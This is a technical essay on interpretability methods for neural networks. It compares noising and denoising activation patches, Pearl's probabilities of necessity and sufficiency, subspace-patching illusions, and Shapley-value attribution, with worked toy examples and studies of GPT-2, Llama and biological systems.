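A component may be part of an AND on some prompts and an OR on others. Pearl defined two probabilities that can describe such a mixture, for a cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$ that are each either true or false. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) as

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\, Y = \text{true})$$

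$$\mathrm{PS} = P(Y_{x} = \text{true} \mid X = \text{false},\, Y = \text{false})$$

Here $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome if $X$ had been false, and $Y_x$ is the outcome if $X$ had been true. PN is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. PS is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

Let $X$ mean that a component has its clean activation, and $Y$ that the model gives the right answer. Suppose the model is right on every clean prompt and wrong on every corrupted one. Then the probability that $X$ is necessary for $Y$ (PN) is the share of prompt pairs on which noising breaks the behaviour. The probability that $X$ is sufficient for $Y$ (PS) is the share on which denoising restores it.

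A component might combine with another as an AND on 30 of 100 prompt pairs and as an OR on the other 70. Noising it would break the behaviour only on the AND pairs, so PN would be 0.30. Denoising it would restore the behaviour only on the OR pairs, so PS would be 0.70. The component would therefore rank lower in a study that used only noising than in one that used only denoising.

Tian and Pearl also give the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and fail without it:

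$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(x, y)\,\mathrm{PN} + P(x', y')\,\mathrm{PS}$$

Half of the 200 unpatched runs are clean and half are corrupted, so PNS is $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.50$. It has this value even though the component passes both tests on none of the pairs. Patching the component changes the answer only in the clean run on an AND pair, and only in the corrupted run on an OR pair.

If noising has an average score of 0.3, the component may be fully necessary on 30% of the pairs, or it may contribute 30% of the metric on all of them. The average score is therefore not the same as either probability, and researchers need the scores for individual pairs to distinguish the two cases.

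Outside neural networks, scientists usually have to estimate these probabilities because they cannot rerun the same case with only the cause changed. Suppose people are exposed to a chemical at random, and 60% of exposed people fall ill compared with 40% of unexposed people. Tian and Pearl's bounds imply that the exposure was necessary for between a third and all of the illnesses among exposed people. If the chemical also never prevents the illness, the share is exactly a third. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* applies the same two definitions to past data in ecology.

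With a network, PN and PS for a set of prompts are counts. Some uncertainty remains about prompts outside the set, and the counts depend on where the researcher sets the threshold between success and failure.

Many papers report only noising or only denoising. Joshi and colleagues describe how papers often go from finding that patching some components changes a behaviour to claiming that those components are the mechanism. That claim implies that the components are necessary and that no others could produce the behaviour, but a patch that produces the behaviour shows neither. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing this gap between evidence and claim.

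### How corruption and metrics change the score

In denoising, the host is a corrupted run, so the score depends on how much the corruption has damaged the rest of the model. Zhang and Nanda's two corruption methods, swapping a key word and adding random noise to its initial vector, do different amounts of damage. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Researchers first used noise in causal tracing, a form of denoising used to find where models process facts.

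In the John and Mary task, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name on clean prompts. When the names were swapped, the heads behaved the same way, with the roles of the two names reversed. When noise was added, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. The noise therefore disrupted the heads' normal behaviour as well as removing information about the answer.

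Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, whose output affects which name the name movers copy. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalised score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The lower score is probably due to damage in the name movers' other inputs, which restoring these heads could not repair, rather than to the heads being only half sufficient.

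Noise doesn't always lower the scores. It had larger effects in factual recall, although swapping gave the sharper result for some arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because it keeps the model on familiar kinds of input. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than the original studies used, a model can recover the right answer without any patch.

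The metric can change which part of the prompt appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda denoised MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at each token of a fact's subject. When they had corrupted the prompt with a swap, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens measured by the probability of the answer, but only 1.22 times measured by the logit difference. When they had used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect on probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect on logit difference.

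In the John and Mary task, Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two opposing heads when they measured probability, because the correct name's average probability was only 0.03 after the swap. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, that probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads. They still detected both with the logit difference.

Patching several layers together can also have a larger effect than the single patches suggest. Zhang and Nanda denoised groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers, corrupting the input with noise and measuring effects in probability. The largest joint effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the corresponding sums of single-layer effects. Layers in an AND arrangement would produce this pattern, since restoring one at a time achieves little. Changes that add up in logits can also multiply in probabilities, but the excess was typically at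 least 20% across metrics and corruption methods, so this explains only part of it.

### Looking for gates in real models

Zhang and Nanda used only denoising patches and left the comparison with noising to later work. Chen and colleagues used both to search for circuits in GPT-2 small, with three search methods on three tasks. They classified a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did.

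To check the labels on the John and Mary task, they removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR connections, removing one did little. For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The toy examples predict these patterns.

The labels were also consistent with what the heads do. AND connections mostly came from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which find what followed an earlier occurrence of a word, needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

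Noising alone also gave less stable results. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. For circuits of 1,000 connections in the John and Mary task, noising alone produced about 22 more differences than the combined method when both used a greedy search, and about 90 more when both used a method that learns which connections to keep. When both used gradients, noising alone produced only about 5 more, because gradients miss OR connections altogether instead of picking one at random.

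The proportions of the three types are less informative, because they depended heavily on the search method. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of each, while the learned method found mostly additive connections. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the denoising circuit is too small, it leaves out additive connections, which then get mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits the same size. This gave acceptable error scores, but equal size is still an assumption. They also acknowledge that adding denoising did not make the circuits reproduce the model's output significantly better.

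Later work has put the method to practical use. *CLUE* (2025) applies it to unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular knowledge from a model, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies it to post-training. Both explain the asymmetry by the starting state. Noising starts with every component at 1 and tests which losses matter, while denoising starts with every component at 0 and tests for gains.

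Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, report an AND-like pattern in the layer of GPT-2 small that contains two of the S-inhibition heads. They trained patches to change the model's information about which name came first, and counted how often the prediction changed accordingly. When they patched all the heads but one, leaving out either of these two reduced success the most. Yet patching one of them alone never worked, and patching both worked less than 20% of the time. The count may exaggerate the pattern, because heads whose effects simply add up would also appear to work only together if no single head could shift the prediction far enough to flip it.

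If two components can fully replace each other, removing either one does nothing and removing both does a lot, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. If both components are needed (an AND arrangement), removing either one does as much damage as removing both, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features in groups of three from a model of single cells, and the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in only 0.14%. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but an AND arrangement fits this pattern better. Denoising the features one at a time would test more directly whether they are interchangeable.

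### Patches that create a new route

A successful patch shows that the inserted value can produce the behaviour, but the model may not normally produce it that way. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this for patches that replace only one direction within a component's activation.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

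Let the host input be 1 and the source input be 5. Patching both $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1. Patching only the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally changes their sum from 1 to 5 but keeps their difference at 1, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as patching $h_3$. This happens because the variation in the disconnected value $h_1$ makes the dormant value $h_2$ nonzero.

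Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would change the model's information about which name came first. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. They then trained a second direction for the same purpose in the residual stream just after the layer, and tested both directions on new names and sentences.

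| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

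In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output on its own, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, the effect remained under both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't reveal something the layer has learned.

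Wu and colleagues regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test for the illusion also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the direction of $h_3$ has a disconnected part too. When they removed that part and patched with the rest, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, an 80% smaller effect.

That figure depends on the scaling. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1, and what is left of $h_3$ has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output to 5, and nothing is lost. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test as well, because the toy network has only one direction that affects its output. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though their calculation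 overstates the problem. The test can separate them better in GPT-2 small, where 768 dimensions can affect the output.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak, since the patch flipped only about 4% of predictions, and treat this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model's confidence could drop from 50.5% to 50.25%, which would cut the logit difference by about 50% without changing the answer. In the John and Mary task, however, the average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% from there leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a substantial change even though the answer stays the same.

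Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training might have produced a direction that only returns one particular answer.

Despite the dispute, the two groups agree about the layer. Wu and colleagues' search gave about 4% success in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, and they conclude that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The direction's partial success is evidence of what a patch can make the layer do, and patching the whole layer was the simplest way to check whether the layer normally does it. Patches of whole components are less prone to this problem because they insert an activation that the model has produced, although that activation may never occur alongside the rest of the run being patched.

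### An objection from biology

Biologists have argued over the same vocabulary. In 2018, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara objected to the phrase "necessary and sufficient", which appears in about 3,500 papers a year (Nature, 2018). In formal logic, a condition is sufficient only if the outcome follows whenever the condition holds. Nature's article, *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience*, gives the example of the gene *eyeless*, which biologists often call both necessary and sufficient for a retina to develop. The gene is necessary, but it is not sufficient in the logical sense because a retina needs other genes too.

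The Yoshiharas would usually replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", according to EASE's *The phrase “necessary and sufficient”* (2018). Anderson and Sternberg (2019) reply in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”* that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, not in the logician's sense.

The objection applies equally to patching. The neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example scores 1 on both noising and denoising, yet its activation produces "Prize" only because later parts of the model turn it into a logit. "Indispensable" and "inducing" describe the two results well and are harder to mistake for logical claims than "necessary" and "sufficient". Anderson and Sternberg's defence also works for patching, as long as researchers state which prompts and host run they used.

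Biologists have also found that tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory. According to several earlier studies, animals can retrieve memories without it, but it can still be sufficient for retrieval. Researchers who relied only on those studies when planning their experiments might never have tested whether it was sufficient.

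## What does a Shapley value measure?

Noising measures a component's effect when all other components are clean, and denoising measures it when they are all corrupted. The Shapley value averages the component's effect over these two states and all the mixed states in between, where some of the other components are clean and the rest are corrupted.

### Components as players

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players can divide what they earn together. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) points out that damaging several parts of a system at once creates the same structure as such a game. The components are the players. A coalition $S$ is a set of components left intact while the researcher ablates all the others, and its value $v(S)$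 is the resulting metric.

Suppose a researcher ablates every component and then restores them one at a time in a random order. Each component changes the metric by some amount when it joins, and its Shapley value is that amount averaged over all $n!$ orders. What a component adds depends only on which components are already there, so we can group the orders by that set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

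Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components. The fraction is the share of orderings in which the members of $S$ come before component $i$ and all other components come after it. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains the fraction this way when applying the formula to teams of language models.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the intact network and the fully ablated one.
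- Two components get the same score if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- A component that never changes the metric gets zero.
- If a metric is the sum of two others, a component's score on it is the sum of its scores on those two.

Ghorbani and Zou give a practical use for the last property. Hospitals that can't share patient data could each score a model's components on their own patients and then add up the scores.

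### A share of credit

For two components $A$ and $B$ that work in parallel, the formula becomes

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of denoising $A$, and the second is the effect of noising it. The Shapley value is their mean.

| How the components combine | Denoising $A$ | Noising $A$ | Shapley value of $A$ |
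|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both are needed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR: either will do | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Additive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both or neither | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A score of 1/2 is a component's share of the credit for a total of 1. It therefore doesn't show whether the component is necessary, sufficient or partly both.

In the last row, the network works when both components are present or both are absent, and fails when only one is present. Ghorbani and Zou use a similar pair of neurons as an example of an interaction that the Shapley value takes into account. The interaction does enter the average, but each neuron's Shapley value is 0, even though removing either one from the intact network breaks the behaviour.

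One remedy is to report the separate effects as well as the Shapley value. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) scores words and edits in prompts. For each one, it reports the Shapley value, the effect of adding it first and the effect of adding it last. All three numbers are equal if the words and edits don't interact.

Three interchangeable components each get 1/3, whether any one of them is enough or all three are needed. In the first case, whichever joins first adds 1 and the others add nothing. In the second, whichever joins last adds 1. With twenty such components, each gets 1/20 and may rank below a minor component that has no duplicates. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra's string section, where each player has a small Shapley value because the others can cover for them,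 but their values can add up to a large total.

With more than two components, the Shapley value need not equal the mean of the noising and denoising effects. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three components. Restoring one alone achieves nothing, and removing one leaves the two that are needed, so every component scores 0 on both tests. But each has a Shapley value of 1/3, because it joins second in a third of the orders and completes the pair when it does. Denoising measures a component's effect when it joins first, and noising measures its effect when it joins last. In a network of $n$ components, these two cases make up only $2/n$ of the orders, or 0.2% for 1,000 components.

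### When one component feeds another

Even with just two components, the mean of the noising and denoising effects can differ from the Shapley value if one component feeds the other. Let $u$ be an early component and $m$ a later one that copies it, with the metric $y = m$. In the clean run $u = 1$, and in the corrupted run $u = 0$. Noising either component lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, and denoising either one raises it from 0 to 1, so the mean of the two effects is 1 for each component. These means can't be Shapley values, because Shapley values would have to add up to 1, the total change in $y$.

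Denoising $u$ restores the output because $m$ is recomputed from the restored $u$. But the coalition $\{u\}$ has value 0, because $m$ is outside the coalition and stays at its baseline even when $u$ is restored.

For a coalition that contains only $m$, the researcher has to decide what "intact" means. They could recompute $m$ from the ablated $u$, which gives 0, or pin $m$ to its clean value of 1. They could also start from the corrupted run, pin the coalition's members to their clean values, and let everything else recompute.

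| Members of the coalition | Other components | $v(u)$ | $v(m)$ | $v(u,m)$ | Share of $u$ | Share of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Fixed at baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pinned to clean values | Fixed at baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pinned to clean values | Recompute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first game treats the chain as an AND, and the third treats it as an OR. In the first, a component's effect when it joins last equals its noising effect, but its effect when it joins first doesn't equal its denoising effect. In the third, the reverse is true. The second game gives all the credit to $m$, whose clean value already reflects $u$'s effect. This game's scores match the two components' direct effects on the output.

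The first game suits questions about damage because it shows what the network would do with some of its parts missing. Ghorbani and Zou use it, as do most of the studies below.

The choice also affects attempts to build causal order into the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. For input features, this is meant to credit a cause for anything that merely follows from it. It works for the chain in the third game, where $u$ joins first and gets the full 1. But in the first game, $u$ adds nothing when it joins because $m$ is still missing, so $m$ gets all the credit.

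### From worm neurons to language models

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes these scores from experiments that disable several parts of a system at once. Keinan and colleagues tested the method on a model of the nerve circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and on data from experiments that temporarily cooled parts of cats' brains.

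Biologists can rarely test every combination of components, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the missing results. They analysed experiments in which a laser had destroyed up to eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, which normally crawls towards certain chemicals. The experiments covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations. The ASE pair had the highest Shapley value for all four chemicals studied. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, which fits later evidence that it helps the worm avoid toxins.

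The statistical model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in the measured results. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions, because errors tend to cancel when the predictions are averaged. The errors must be unbiased for this to work, which is hard to check for combinations with many missing neurons if most experiments destroy only a few.

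Researchers can run an artificial network with any combination of its components, but there are too many combinations to run them all. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that a model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion. Researchers usually sample random orders of the components instead. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) describes more efficient versions of the multi-perturbation method and tests them on networks of up to 100 elements that control simulated agents looking for food.

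Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They replaced each missing filter's output with its mean and let the rest of the network recompute. They sampled orders and used two shortcuts to reduce the computation. They treated a filter's contribution as zero once so many others were missing that the network had stopped working, and they concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. In a smaller network, the second shortcut cut the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from ordinary sampling.

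Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove 30 filters chosen by Shapley value to reduce accuracy to chance, but about twice as many chosen by conductance, the score based on Integrated Gradients. They also found the filters for particular classes, such as zebras, more effectively with Shapley values than by ablating one filter at a time. This test removes many filters together, so it favours a score that gives credit to filters with backups.

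If small coalitions in a large network are worth nothing, a component adds almost nothing when it joins early, and nearly all its credit comes from coalitions that are complete enough to work. The Shapley value is then closer to a measure of necessity under varying amounts of damage than to an even mixture of necessity and sufficiency.

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) restricts the coalitions much further. It treats each attention and MLP layer as a player and removes at most four neighbouring layers at a time. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this leaves about 250 combinations instead of $2^{64}$. The three highest-scoring layers received 29.1% of the total credit in this model, 37.0% in the 70-billion-parameter version and 37.5% in Mixtral 8x7B. These layers were all near the input, and removing just one could reduce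 accuracy to the level of random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues present this single-layer ablation as a cross-check on the Shapley values. The check is weak because the Shapley calculation leaves out at most four of the 64 layers at a time, so the two methods measure nearly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues also say that this restriction makes the scores too high but keeps their order accurate. That may not hold for a layer whose backup is far away in the network, since the method never removes the two together.

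In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Most combinations of experts therefore never work together. *SHAPE* (2026) chooses which experts to prune using a Shapley-style score based on the groups that the router actually forms. This score reflects an expert's contribution in normal use rather than its contribution after arbitrary other experts have been removed.

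Some Shapley values measure something other than a component's effect on the model's answer. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes approximate Shapley values for attention heads, but it defines the value of a coalition of heads as the joint entropy of the positions they attend to most strongly. A head can therefore have a high score because its attention varies a lot, even if the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

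An ordinary Shapley value also gives only one number per component, so it can't show which parts of a long output the component affects. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends multi-perturbation analysis to map each unit's contributions across pixels, tokens or logits.

### What a negative score means

A component with a negative Shapley value lowers the metric on average. Ghorbani and Zou used such scores to repair a network that classified faces by gender and was much less accurate on black women. They scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on a balanced set of faces and removed the most harmful ones. Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy on the balanced set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, without retraining.

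Removing a component with a negative Shapley value doesn't always help, though. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared Shapley values with single lesions in a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 had little effect on the game score, yet it had the highest Shapley value.

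They then cut individual connections. Neuron 0 is the output that makes the agent do nothing. An input connection excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection did more damage than any other single cut, because the agent then kept choosing to do nothing. Cutting only the input connection did no harm, and cutting both restored normal play.

A simplified version of this game has two players, the self-connection and the input, and a value of 1 for normal play and 0 for a stuck agent. The agent gets stuck only when the input is present without the self-connection. The self-connection adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The input adds −1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is −1/2. The Shapley values in the full network had the same signs. Removing the input because of its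 negative score would not improve play, since the input does harm only when the self-connection is missing.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That is fair if the aim is to find a component's average contribution over many kinds of damage. But the single lesions correctly showed that the intact network could lose neuron 0 with little effect on its play.

### Objections from work on input features

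Most criticism of Shapley values concerns their use on input features. Kumar and colleagues begin with the problem of how to replace an absent feature. If a model's third input is always the product of the first two, replacing the third alone creates an input that could never occur, but the model's response to it still affects the Shapley values.

This objection is stronger for components. All coalition sizes are equally likely in a random order, so half the components are missing on average. Ablation can create unfamiliar activations, and the resulting damage is likely to be much worse than when only one component is missing. Sampling only nearly complete coalitions reduces the problem but changes the quantity being measured.

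For input features, one alternative is to draw the absent values from those that plausibly occur with the present ones. This makes the inputs realistic, but a feature the model ignores can get credit because it helps predict one the model uses. Ablating components avoids this problem because it changes the network directly.

Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a duplicate feature changes the scores of the others. The same happens with components. Suppose a behaviour needs both $A$ and $B$, so each gets 1/2. If $B$ is a pair of interchangeable heads, $B_1$ and $B_2$, counted separately, $A$ gets 2/3 and each head gets 1/6. The network hasn't changed, but the credit for $A$ has risen and the total for the two heads has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. Any division of credit depends on the set of players, and in a network the researcher decides whether the players are neurons, heads or layers,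 so scores from studies that divide the network differently aren't comparable.

The uniqueness proof is a reason to choose Shapley values only for someone who needs symmetry, the zero rule and additivity. Kumar and colleagues point out that if we drop any one of these properties, other ways of dividing the total also qualify.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, raise a different objection, which applies even when Shapley values are computed exactly. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing the values of those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They show that an irrelevant feature can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

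An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and take the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. Fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4 before either feature is known and 1/2 once we know that $x_2 = 0$. So $x_2$ contributes −1/4 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, −1/8.

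*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for true-or-false functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can get a score of zero.

The natural reply is that none of Shapley's four properties concerns relevance in this sense. The −1/8 is a correct average change, and the mistake is to read it as showing which features guarantee the prediction. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the formula, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the prediction depends on.

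The objection applies to components only if some of them work against the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour either occurs or fails, and restoring a component never makes it fail. Then any component that turns a failing coalition into a working one belongs to some minimal working coalition, meaning one that fails if any member is removed. Every component with a nonzero score is therefore relevant, and every relevant component has a positive score, so the misranking can't happen.

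Networks with opposing components don't meet that condition. In the simplified Space Invaders game, keeping the self-connection guarantees normal play whatever happens to the input, so the input is irrelevant in Marques-Silva and Huang's sense. Yet the input's score of −1/2 has the same magnitude as the self-connection's. The score fails in the opposite way for the "both or neither" pair, where both components are relevant but score zero.

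### Recovering the interactions

An interaction index recovers some of the information that averaging removes. Kaufman and colleagues treat two components as a single player and compute its Shapley value. They then subtract each component's own value in a game where the other is always ablated. With only two components, the result is the difference between the noising and denoising effects, so it distinguishes AND, OR and addition, which all give a Shapley value of 1/2. The index is 1 for the simplified Space Invaders pair, as it is for AND. In the full network, Fakhar and Hilgetag found the strongest positive interaction between those two connections.

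Larger groups can interact too. Game theorists describe this with dividends, where a group's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. For OR, each component has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −1. For AND, each component has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 1. Each group's dividend is split equally among its members, and a component's Shapley value is the sum of its shares, which is 1/2 in both cases.

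Kaufman and colleagues used dividends to summarise how five yeast genes help cells survive ultraviolet light. Their simplified description keeps six groups:

| Genes in the group | Dividend |
|---|---|
| *RAD18*, *REV3* | 0.26 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24* | 0.17 |
| *RAD18*, *ELG1* | 0.12 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3*, *RAD24* | 0.20 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3*, *ELG1* | 0.15 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24*, *ELG1* | 0.10 |

Every group contains *RAD18*, so deleting that gene lowers the predicted survival score from 1 to 0. The gene contributes nothing alone. Its Shapley value in this description is half the sum of the first three dividends plus a third of the sum of the last three, or 0.425. The list of dividends shows that the other genes' contributions all depend on *RAD18*, which can't be determined from the Shapley value alone.

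Measuring interactions takes a lot of computation, because a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and far more groups of three. Even in their tiny network, Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the number of sampled orders from 1,000 to 100 when they measured pairs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the computation by looking for a small number of strong interactions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it found that interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers. Pruning heads with this method also kept the model more accurate on history questions than pruning with a method that didn't include interactions.

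Modelling interactions may be unnecessary for finding a few important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* uses ProxySPEX and a simpler method, which estimates only each head's separate effect, to find the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for mathematics. The simpler method did about as well with 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads as ProxySPEX did with 500 across 96 heads. But ProxySPEX was given only a tenth of the evaluations used in its original experiments, and the test measured only how much accuracy fell when all five heads were removed. Doing well on that test doesn't require knowing how the heads work together.

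## What does it mean when the measures disagree?

A component can have five different scores without any of them being wrong, because each score describes a different change to the network. Disagreement between the scores is therefore evidence about how the component works with the others. A small network shows which disagreements to expect:

$$y = (a + b - ab) + cd + 4e + m, \qquad m = u$$

The term $a + b - ab$ is 1 if either $a$ or $b$ is 1, and $cd$ is 1 only if both $c$ and $d$ are 1. In the clean run every component is 1 except $e$, which is 0, so $y = 3$. In the corrupted run every component is 0, so $y = 0$.

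The table gives the size of each score in units of $y$. We compute the direct effect by replacing a component's clean activation with its corrupted one and holding all other components at their clean values. For the Shapley value, members of a coalition recompute their activations from their inputs, and the other components stay at their corrupted values.

| Component | Gradient at the clean run | Direct effect | Noising | Denoising | Shapley value |
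|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $c$, $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $e$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $m$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The gradient ranks $e$ first, although $e$ scores 0 on every other measure. Noising gives $c$ and $d$ the same score as $u$ and $m$, and gives $a$ and $b$ 0, while denoising gives $a$ and $b$ the same score as $u$ and $m$, and gives $c$ and $d$ 0. The Shapley value is the same for all six active components. Across all seven components, the correlation between the noising and denoising scores is −0.17, even though both sets of scores are exact.

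### From a pattern to a diagnosis

| Pattern | Likely structure | What to rule out first | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low noising, high denoising ($a$, $b$) | Redundancy | A metric near its ceiling | Remove pairs |
| High noising, low denoising ($c$, $d$) | Joint dependence | A metric near its floor, or a corruption that damages other components | Restore pairs |
| High gradient, low scores elsewhere ($e$) | A silent component | A component with the same nonzero activation in both runs | Look at the activation, then ablate to zero |
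| Low direct effect, high noising and denoising ($u$) | An upstream component | A direct-effect method that misreads early outputs | Remove the component while holding later ones at their clean values |

The metric alone can produce either of the first two patterns. Suppose two components each add 5 to a logit difference, and the metric is whether the answer is right. If the difference is +9 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, removing either component from the clean run gives +4, and so does restoring it in the corrupted run. The answer is right both times, so noising scores 0 and denoising scores 1, as for $a$ and $b$. If the difference is +1 in the clean run and −9 in the corrupted run, both patches give −4. The answer is then wrong both times, so noising scores 1 and denoising scores 0, as for $c$ and $d$. If the metric is the logit difference itself, every one of these patches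 scores 0.5.

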